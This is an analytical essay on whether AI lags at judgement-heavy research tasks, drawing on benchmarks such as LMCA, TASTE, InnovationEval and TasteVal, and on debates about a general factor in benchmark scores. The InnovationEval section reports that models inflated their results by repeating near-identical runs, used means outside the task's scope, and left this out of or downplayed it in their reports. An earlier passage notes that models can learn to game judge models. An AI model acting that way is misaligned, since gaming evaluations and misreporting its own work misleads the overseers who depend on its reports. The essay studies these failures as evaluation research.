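Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model writes eight proofs of the same theorem in Lean and the checker accepts two. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each accepted proof and −0.25 for each rejected one. Training on these values makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the accepted proofs, without any human grading.

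Now suppose the model writes eight plans for finding out why language models make things up. Carrying out all eight would give the most reliable reward, but it could take months of work and a lot of computation. Even then, a good plan might fail through bad luck or poor execution.

Developers could instead ask experts which plans are better, but experts disagree. If experts pick the better of two plans 75% of the time, then in 100 comparisons the better plan will win about 50 more than the worse one. If they pick it only 53% of the time, the expected margin is 6, which is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 10. Training would then often reward the worse plan.

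Another model can judge the plans at little cost, but the model in training may learn to write plans that score higher without being better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tries to improve such judges. It reports evidence that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) brings out models' ability to evaluate arguments on subjects such as philosophy, and it suggests using the method to produce rewards.

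A program can also check part of a task that requires judgement. In an example from DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy group, a model is asked to map how the claims in a list support or attack each other. A program can check that the map is in a valid format and has the right number of points, but a map that passes could still misrepresent every argument.

These difficulties are a good reason to expect AI to lag on judgement-heavy tasks, but they do not show how large the lag is or whether it is growing.

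### METR's tests of judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on how well AI does work relevant to AI research. It adds more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including two that depend heavily on judgement.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR to use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program can check that an evaluation runs, but not that it measures an ability worth knowing about. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article, says the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

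The design results did improve. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on this task, but it rated some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can be slightly above METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use. The results support the claim that AI is weak at this work, but not that it has stopped improving.

Evidence on how fast AI is improving at tasks that require judgement is limited. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

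In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It showed a related weakness on a separate, more open-ended research task, where it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The model could be very good at reaching a stated goal but choose badly when it had to set the goal itself.

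### Rating arguments and research proposals

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a larger test of how well models judge arguments. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built it from subjects such as decision theory and philosophy, where experts often disagree about the conclusion but can still judge whether an argument is good. Cooper, who helped build LMCA, hopes that AI will help people understand and plan for the risks of AI, and points out that in much of this work there is no practical way to learn from experiments.

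According to Epoch AI, the dataset contains 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the experts rate, among other things, how central the disputed point is to the position, how successfully the argument attacks that point, and how much of the argument is "dead weight". They also give an overall rating, because an argument can be correct but attack only a minor point.

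A model's score is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. If the experts rate four arguments 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates them 60, 70, 80 and 90, the model scores 100 even though it rated every argument higher than the experts did. LMCA tests whether a model can tell better arguments from worse ones, but not whether its ratings are at the right level or whether it can produce a good argument itself.

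The highest realistic score is about 85, because experts do not fully agree. The team estimated this limit from about 50 arguments that four to six people had rated independently. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 in September, so the philosophical arguments in METR's November update may well come from the same dataset. If so, METR's finding and the LMCA results are not independent evidence.

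*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a smaller test of whether models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Fable 5 scored highest, choosing correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error of the top score is about 5 points, so even the best model was only slightly better than chance.

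People found the task hard too. The researchers who supplied the reference answers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then kept only judgements made with strong confidence. This raised the answers' agreement with those of other researchers from 53% to 68%.

A commenter on *TASTE* questioned whether models had really done worse than people, since the people could discuss their answers and the models could not. The person who replied conceded the difference but thought it more principled to vary how much reasoning the models do. Fable 5 scored 48% at its low reasoning setting and improved with more reasoning. The test is therefore good evidence that models cannot yet predict what researchers conclude after discussion, but weaker evidence that a model judges proposals worse than a researcher working alone does.

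### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can carry out a whole research project, from idea to result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, which compares the AI's work with a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its method slowed training, and it raised its score partly by means outside the task's scope. After adjusting for both, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

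Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method has no effect and its scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these runs only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A reader who trusted either report would have mistaken a useless or borrowed method for a discovery.

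The models had trouble with more than coming up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they did not match the original result either. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the testers gave it the paper.

The critics' explanation does not fit InnovationEval neatly, because AI failed even though a program could measure how well the new training methods worked. However, this version of the test compares AI with only one paper, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

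### TasteVal

AI has already overtaken human experts on *TasteVal*, another test of research ability. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problems, so it measures only the last two.

The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The AI under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in general terms. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

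Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the hours of computation an expert needs to reach a score divided by the hours a model needs to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to taking about 17 hours to reach a score that takes the best expert 40. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including computation, and $9,123 for an expert.

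Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results separately from the compute multiplier, so a multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that the results were 2.3 times as good. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A forecaster who used only the multiplier would expect much faster progress than one who used the scores.

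The fixed coding agent keeps programming skill out of the comparison, but it does not seem to explain the models' success. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through a separate coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error.

Being able to see how well each experiment worked probably helps the researcher more. A program scores every submission, typically in under ten minutes, on data of the same kind as the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to check, and warn that their results may therefore overstate how well AI would do in real research.

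They made harder versions of four tasks to find out how much the models depended on this feedback. In these versions, the researcher could no longer see any scores or how the program calculated them. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not attempted these versions, so the results do not show whether people would have lost as much.

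### What TasteVal does not require

TasteVal also rewards good use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found no component new to the literature, even in the experts' work. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed an existing method. Researchers could therefore do well on these tasks without inventing anything, so the results do not show that AI is less inventive than people.

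InnovationEval requires more of the model, which has to find a new method and make it work. The standard is a result that its human authors thought worth publishing. The table compares the two tests with METR's evaluation-design task.

| Test | Can the AI measure its progress automatically? | Does the task ask for something new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Yes | No | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
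| TasteVal with scores hidden | No | No | Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient as with scores |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains |
| METR's evaluation design | No | Yes | METR's researchers found no design useful |

AI seems to do worse when it cannot measure its progress and when it has to produce something new. The tests used different models and human standards, so they cannot show which of these matters more. But they suggest that the difference between verifiable and judgement-heavy tasks explains only part of AI's weakness.

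The two research tests also share a finding about telling real improvements from chance. In TasteVal, the best human experts measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Deciding whether a result is real takes judgement, even when a program calculates the score.

### Todd's argument that AI is behind but not slow

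Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. If AI improves at the same rate on these tasks as on easily checked ones but started two years later, it will always look weaker at them, but it will reach any given level with only a two-year delay. A low score today could reflect either this delay or slower growth, so the two sides have to look at how scores change.

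His best evidence on a hard-to-check skill is LMCA, where scores have risen steadily for three years. If the trend continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. The TasteVal experiment also fits his argument. When scores were hidden, newer and older models lost similar proportions of their efficiency, so there was no sign that progress is slower without scores. If efficiency doubles every three months, losing half of it puts a model about three months behind. That estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how a large gap in efficiency can amount to a short delay.

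Other evidence he gives is weaker. He reports that about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue. This shows that people buy them, but sales also depend on price and on how many such books there are. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to that of famous authors more than half the time. This compares quality directly, but liking a piece of text is different from judging a novel.

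Todd also argues that checkability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but they take longer. But if feedback takes a month instead of a minute, a model completes one round of learning in the time that would otherwise allow about 43,000. Developers can try many plans at once, but the model cannot learn from any of them until the results arrive.

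The last part of his argument is that skill at verifiable tasks carries over to others. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement on TasteVal may be a by-product of general progress, because AI companies may not yet be training directly for the ability it measures. If so, it would be an example of carry-over. But outsiders do not know what the companies train on, and the TasteVal tasks are themselves easy to check.

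Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. He still expects four more years of current trends to make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to check. He thinks it could take as little as a year if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn, since finding such methods is probably a verifiable task. InnovationEval comes close to testing this last idea directly. The models it tested did badly, failing to discover a better training method even though they had a measurable goal.

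### Doubts about the rate

Figures from AI companies suggest that the gap may be growing. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original tests. Faisal cites the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used published data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate that the tasks AI could reliably do in real work were more than 30 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Naam also found that this gap had roughly tripled since June.

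If AI's performance on real work were a fixed time behind and improving at the same steady rate, that ratio would stay the same. A growing ratio is therefore evidence against the simplest version of Todd's argument. But employees' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides how easy they are to check. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is.

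Comparisons within METR's older set of tasks do not settle whether AI lags on tasks that cannot be checked automatically. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looks for features of a task that predict whether AI succeeds at it. The effects were small, and one was the opposite of what was expected. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough, reached significance, and it did so barely and on one measure. The author still believes that AI is unusually strong at certain kinds of task and suspects that the pattern is clearer outside METR's set. Most tasks in the set were easy to check, so they were poorly suited to measuring the effect of checkability.

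Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. His comments support the view that AI is weak at such tasks now, but not a firm forecast of whether it will improve.

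### The problem of scoring judgement

Any test of judgement needs a score, and a task that experts can score consistently is already partly checkable. LMCA's experts discuss large disagreements and revise their ratings. *TASTE* keeps only the comparisons that researchers felt strongly confident about. Both choices make the results more reliable but remove many of the cases where judgement is hardest.

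Some tests replace expert judgement with a measurable outcome. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces *TastyBench*, a test that uses the rate at which papers gain citations as a sign of how much they helped their field. A program can easily calculate this rate, but a fashionable paper may gain citations faster than an important one in a small field.

When AI improves on a test of judgement, critics can reply that the test covers only the part of judgement that is easier to check. But developers could use the same scores as rewards in training, so a good test may also help them improve AI's judgement. Where experts cannot agree at all, critics have no basis for saying that AI's answers are worse than people's.

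Judging work by its long-term results could avoid some of these problems. AI systems and human researchers could choose their own projects with equal budgets, and other scientists could compare the results several years later. By then, though, developers would have replaced those AI systems many times.

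## Whether scores reveal one general ability

Forecasters would not need good tests of judgement if they could infer it from other scores. They could do so if one general ability explained performance on all kinds of tasks, as many psychologists believe it does in people. Whether such an ability exists also affects premise 4, that general intelligence requires the ability to do the hardest human tasks. In psychology, "general intelligence" describes how abilities correlate, not which tasks a person can do.

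### Why exam results predict work in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a single underlying quantity, *g* or the general factor, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. The general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. Estimates of *g* from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* strongly predicts job performance.

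The percentage depends on the correlations between the tests. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variation. For five tests, this is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. A third view is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves a child's reasoning. If either of the last two views is right, *g* is a useful summary of a person's abilities but not the cause of them.

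Exams also predict job performance because people who pass them have usually learned the parts of the job that the exams don't test. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has spent years on hospital wards, while a language model can learn the exam material from text alone.

### What a correlation predicts

Suppose a psychologist measures exam scores and job performance in standard deviations from the average. If the two have a linear relationship with correlation *r*, people who score *z* on the exam will on average perform at *rz* on the job. An exam score 3 standard deviations above average therefore predicts job performance 2.4 above average if *r* is 0.8, but only 0.9 if *r* is 0.3. Both values of *r* are hypothetical.

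Individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of people with that exam result will perform between 1.2 and 3.6 when *r* is 0.8. When *r* is 0.3, the range is −1.0 to 2.8, so some people with outstanding exam results will do the job worse than average.

A correlation measured in one group may not hold in another. Suppose a tutor drills average students on past papers until they score 2 standard deviations above average. At *r* = 0.8, the formula predicts that their job performance will be 1.6 standard deviations above average, but if the drilling only taught them to do well on the exam, their job performance will still be average. Developers train models on large numbers of exam-like tasks, so using the human correlation for AI could lead to the same mistake.

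Even a high correlation between AI models' exam scores and their performance on a job would not show that any of them can do the job. If five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and complete 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of a professional's assignments, the correlation is 1. The exam would rank the models correctly, but the best one would fail 95% of the assignments. Similarly, the models that led Epoch AI's capability rankings in November did not meet its employee standard.

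### A general factor in AI scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. An early study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac covered 591 language models and, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor reflects achievement, meaning what models have learned, and found little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems.

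*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) analysed scores on 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The main sample had 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. If all the correlations were exactly 0.79, by the formula above the first component would account for 81% of the variation; it actually accounted for 79.4%. A standard comparison with random data supported only one factor.

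Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, stand in for paid work. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of these from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation between models, while a three-factor representation explained 81%. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on these tests. But the 11 predictors always included the other three work-related benchmarks, and Zhu had no measure of how the models performed in actual jobs.

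Much of the factor may reflect progress over time. Release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's factor. Benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection also have a high average correlation, 0.73, but Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

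To correct for release date, Zhu removed the part of each score that it could predict. The first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. In an even smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of all variation from 90% to 77%. The general factor therefore seems to reflect more than improvement over time, but comparing models across several years exaggerates it.

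Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But the second figure comes from only four models, and studies with larger samples have found shares above 64%. Zhu's is one, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The studies used different tests, so they do not rule out a decline, but the evidence for one is weak.

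Other studies have found narrower factors alongside the general one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 openly available models, many of them modified versions of the same few originals. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores best. Larger models generally did better, but improvement on one benchmark was sometimes accompanied by worse results on another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found a strong common trait across exam subjects, though mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly.

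*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor across 83 models. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for performance on letter-string analogies, which test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. But a single kind of puzzle may be too narrow to control for all the effects of general ability.

The number of factors found depends partly on the method. One study of 29 models found three, and another of 60 models found eight. *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise because factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. If benchmarks leave out most management work and almost all tasks with slow feedback, factor analysis cannot show whether the abilities needed for that work belong to the general factor.

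### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and extends the item model, treating each whole benchmark as an item:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The slope, which the item model lacks, controls how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability.

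Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, as its *Methodology* explains. It uses only benchmark scores, so the index does not assume that newer or larger models are better. A program searches for combinations of values that would make the observed scores likely, and reports a range for each model. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

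The table shows expected scores on two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows show the formula's results for recent models.

| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

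Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 169, while Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, so even a gap of about three points can be meaningful. Epoch AI also reports that when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

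The index assumes that one dimension of ability can explain benchmark scores, so it cannot prove that a single general ability exists. It still predicts most individual benchmark scores well, which would be unlikely if the scores were unrelated. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and FrontierCode among the index's benchmarks, so professional tasks also affect the results. But developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make a model look more capable than it is.

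A single scale also works badly for comparing models with people. Skilled non-experts score far below the best models on GPQA, but people score far above those models on questions about furniture assembly.

### One ability or many kinds of training

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability affects performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

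Suppose a developer's four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on programming and 15%, 35%, 55% and 75% on law. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. One growing ability could produce these scores, but so could separate training in each subject that grew at the same pace. The developer could distinguish these explanations only by stopping the training on law while continuing it on programming. Law scores should then keep rising with programming scores if there is one ability, but stall if there are two.

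AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in its own data. The general dimension accounted for about half the variation. The next largest pattern separated models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this pattern "Claudiness" because five Claude models were at the agent-task end and five OpenAI models were at the other. The pattern matched Anthropic's focus on programming agents. If improving one skill improved everything, that focus should have made Claude equally strong in mathematics.

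This evidence is weak because the second pattern was only borderline significant. The data also predate Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have started training Claude more heavily on mathematics, which would fit the contingent explanation, or a general improvement may have made Claude better at mathematics too. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what Anthropic trained Claude on.

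Developers also buy specialised training exercises, which fits the contingent explanation, though they might buy them even if skills carried over well. However, OpenAI says its 2025 olympiad model had very little training aimed at that competition, which is evidence against the contingent explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right, with training carrying over more to related tasks than to distant ones.

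The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the general factor is deep, rising scores are a reason to expect progress even on untested tasks. If it is contingent, scores rise together because developers put money and effort into raising them, and AI will improve only at tasks that developers can train for. Those tasks could still include a great deal of work. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to "putting everything in distribution", meaning training on examples of every kind of task. In practice, developers can make many training exercises about spreadsheets, but few about founding a field of research, because one attempt takes years.

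### A video game and its sequel

A new game can be a small test of whether abilities carry over. In Slay the Spire, players fight up a tower while building a deck of cards, and an early choice can decide whether they win much later. In Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, AI systems play the game for long stretches without help, by clicking on the screen. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting.

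The game is nearly a decade old, so models have probably read a great deal of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart give these win rates at each game's hardest setting:

| Player | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

Astra did better on the sequel, which it knew less about, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. The human results allow a rough correction for this. A top player's odds of winning rise from 5.7 to 1 in the original to 19 to 1 in the sequel, a factor of about 3.4. Multiplying Astra's odds in the original by the same factor gives an expected win rate of 41% in the sequel. Its actual rate was 35%, so knowing less about the sequel seems to have hurt its performance only a little.

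The correction assumes that the easier setting helps people and AI equally, and the human rates are only estimates. The sequel also resembles the original, so the result is evidence that skill carries over to a closely related game, but it is not evidence that skill carries over to office work. Astra's prior knowledge did not make it an expert, since it lost most of its runs at the hardest setting of both games.

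A person who has never done part of a job can usually learn it, and AI may be starting to do the same. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes a test in which models play a board game ten times. Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially with practice. Epoch AI chose a somewhat obscure game because it wanted models to learn it from scratch, as they might have to learn an unfamiliar job. The evidence so far comes from one game, but if this ability extends to real work, it will matter less whether an exam covers the whole job.

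### Definitions that give different verdicts

Suppose one AI system had several of the best results reported so far. It scores 95% on GPQA Diamond and 86% on GDPval, and it learns the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people. But it correctly answers only 41% of the questions about furniture assembly and produces no work that meets Epoch AI's employee standard. Whether this system is generally intelligent depends on the definition.

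| General intelligence means | Verdict on this system | Does premise 4 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that rise and fall together across systems | Yes, if its scores fit the general pattern | No |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Partly: it does so in small games | Not necessarily |
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No, because of the furniture questions | No |
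| Expert ability across nearly all intellectual work | No, by a wide margin | Yes |

The first definition is the one psychologists use. Krakauer concludes that AI models strictly meet it, but he does not think this means they are approaching human-like intelligence. The definition describes a pattern across many systems, so a group of weak models could satisfy it as easily as a group of strong ones. It is therefore of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

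The second view follows François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at a task by using enough training data, so a high score does not necessarily show intelligence. On this view, the system's GPQA result is weak evidence of intelligence, and its performance on new games is much stronger evidence.

The system fails both the adult standard and the expert standard, but forecasts depend on which one is used. Better vision might be enough for it to meet the adult standard, since many adults could not meet Epoch AI's employee standard either. The expert standard requires reliable professional work in almost every field. Critics who rely on premise 4 therefore need to defend the expert standard, and forecasters who predict general intelligence within a few years need to state which standard they mean.

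*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) instead treats general intelligence as a set of separate requirements, such as causal reasoning and connecting words to the things they refer to. It specifies results that would refute this view, including a rank correlation above 0.7 between benchmarks for those two requirements, across at least ten families of leading models released within the same 12 months. The time limit would reduce the effect of general progress on the correlation. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 is higher, but it does not refute the view because it comes from different benchmarks and a broader mix of models.

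Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he does not find the term "AGI" very useful, because AI is much better at some things than others and could transform the economy before it can do everything people do. He would prefer to identify the abilities that matter most and build tests for those. For instance, a forecast that AI will handle most tax returns by a certain year is easier to check than a forecast of general intelligence.

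Greg Burnham thinks a question behind the term is still worth testing: whether an AI's success on one task is strong evidence that it will succeed on another, as it often is in people. He suggests keeping two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and seeing whether AI improves on both at the same time. Even then, a company might have bought training exercises that happened to resemble one of the benchmarks.

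## How well benchmarks have predicted what came next

The argument is that benchmark scores do not predict when AI will reach general intelligence. Nobody can check that until general intelligence arrives, but forecasters have also used scores to predict later scores and AI's effects on the economy. They have often underestimated how fast scores would rise and overestimated how much high-scoring AI would change the economy.

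### Scores rose faster than most forecasters expected

The 2021 estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH is an extreme case of underestimating AI progress, since AI passed that score 15 months later. People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it, though by less. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

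METR's latest figure, from November, is about a work week. The January forecast was therefore probably too low, and the March correction may turn out too high, although METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in *AI 2027* in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

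Checks like this require forecasters to commit themselves before the results are in, as Finnveden did in 2020 in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

### High scores changed the economy less than expected

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI said on its podcast that he had made the opposite error. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have far larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored 50% on GPQA. He accepts that he was naive, but he also sees a pattern in which designers try to capture a broad ability in a test, AI does well on the test, and the practical benefits fall short.

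His other example is GDPval, which OpenAI presented as a possible early indicator of automation. Models now score up to 86% on it, but Adamczewski does not think productivity statistics show a matching change.

Figures on the use of AI also show a more modest effect than benchmark scores suggest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. That share doesn't measure the size of the gains, so it could stay flat while they grew.

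Greg Burnham replied that nobody should have expected GDPval to predict automation, because its tasks are so self-contained. He passed on Florian Brand's comparison of these tasks to fixing bugs or adding small features in software. AI has taken over much of that work and changed how programmers spend their day, but it has not replaced the profession. Burnham also thinks that the investment in AI and the growth in its revenue are themselves large economic effects. He believes businesses would have needed years to find all the uses for GPT-4 even if progress had stopped there.

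Part of the mismatch may therefore be a delay between high benchmark scores and economic effects. If so, a forecast that was wrong about the scores could still be right about the economy. For example, someone in 2020 might have expected AI to answer GPQA-style questions in 2032 and to transform the economy immediately afterwards. The first date was years too late, but the error could be offset by the failure to allow for a delay. Forecasting economic effects requires estimating both future scores and the delay, and benchmark scores don't provide evidence about the delay.

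### How METR measures a time horizon

METR developed the time horizon partly because benchmarks were saturating quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains how METR calculated it.

METR first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

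AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to their results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

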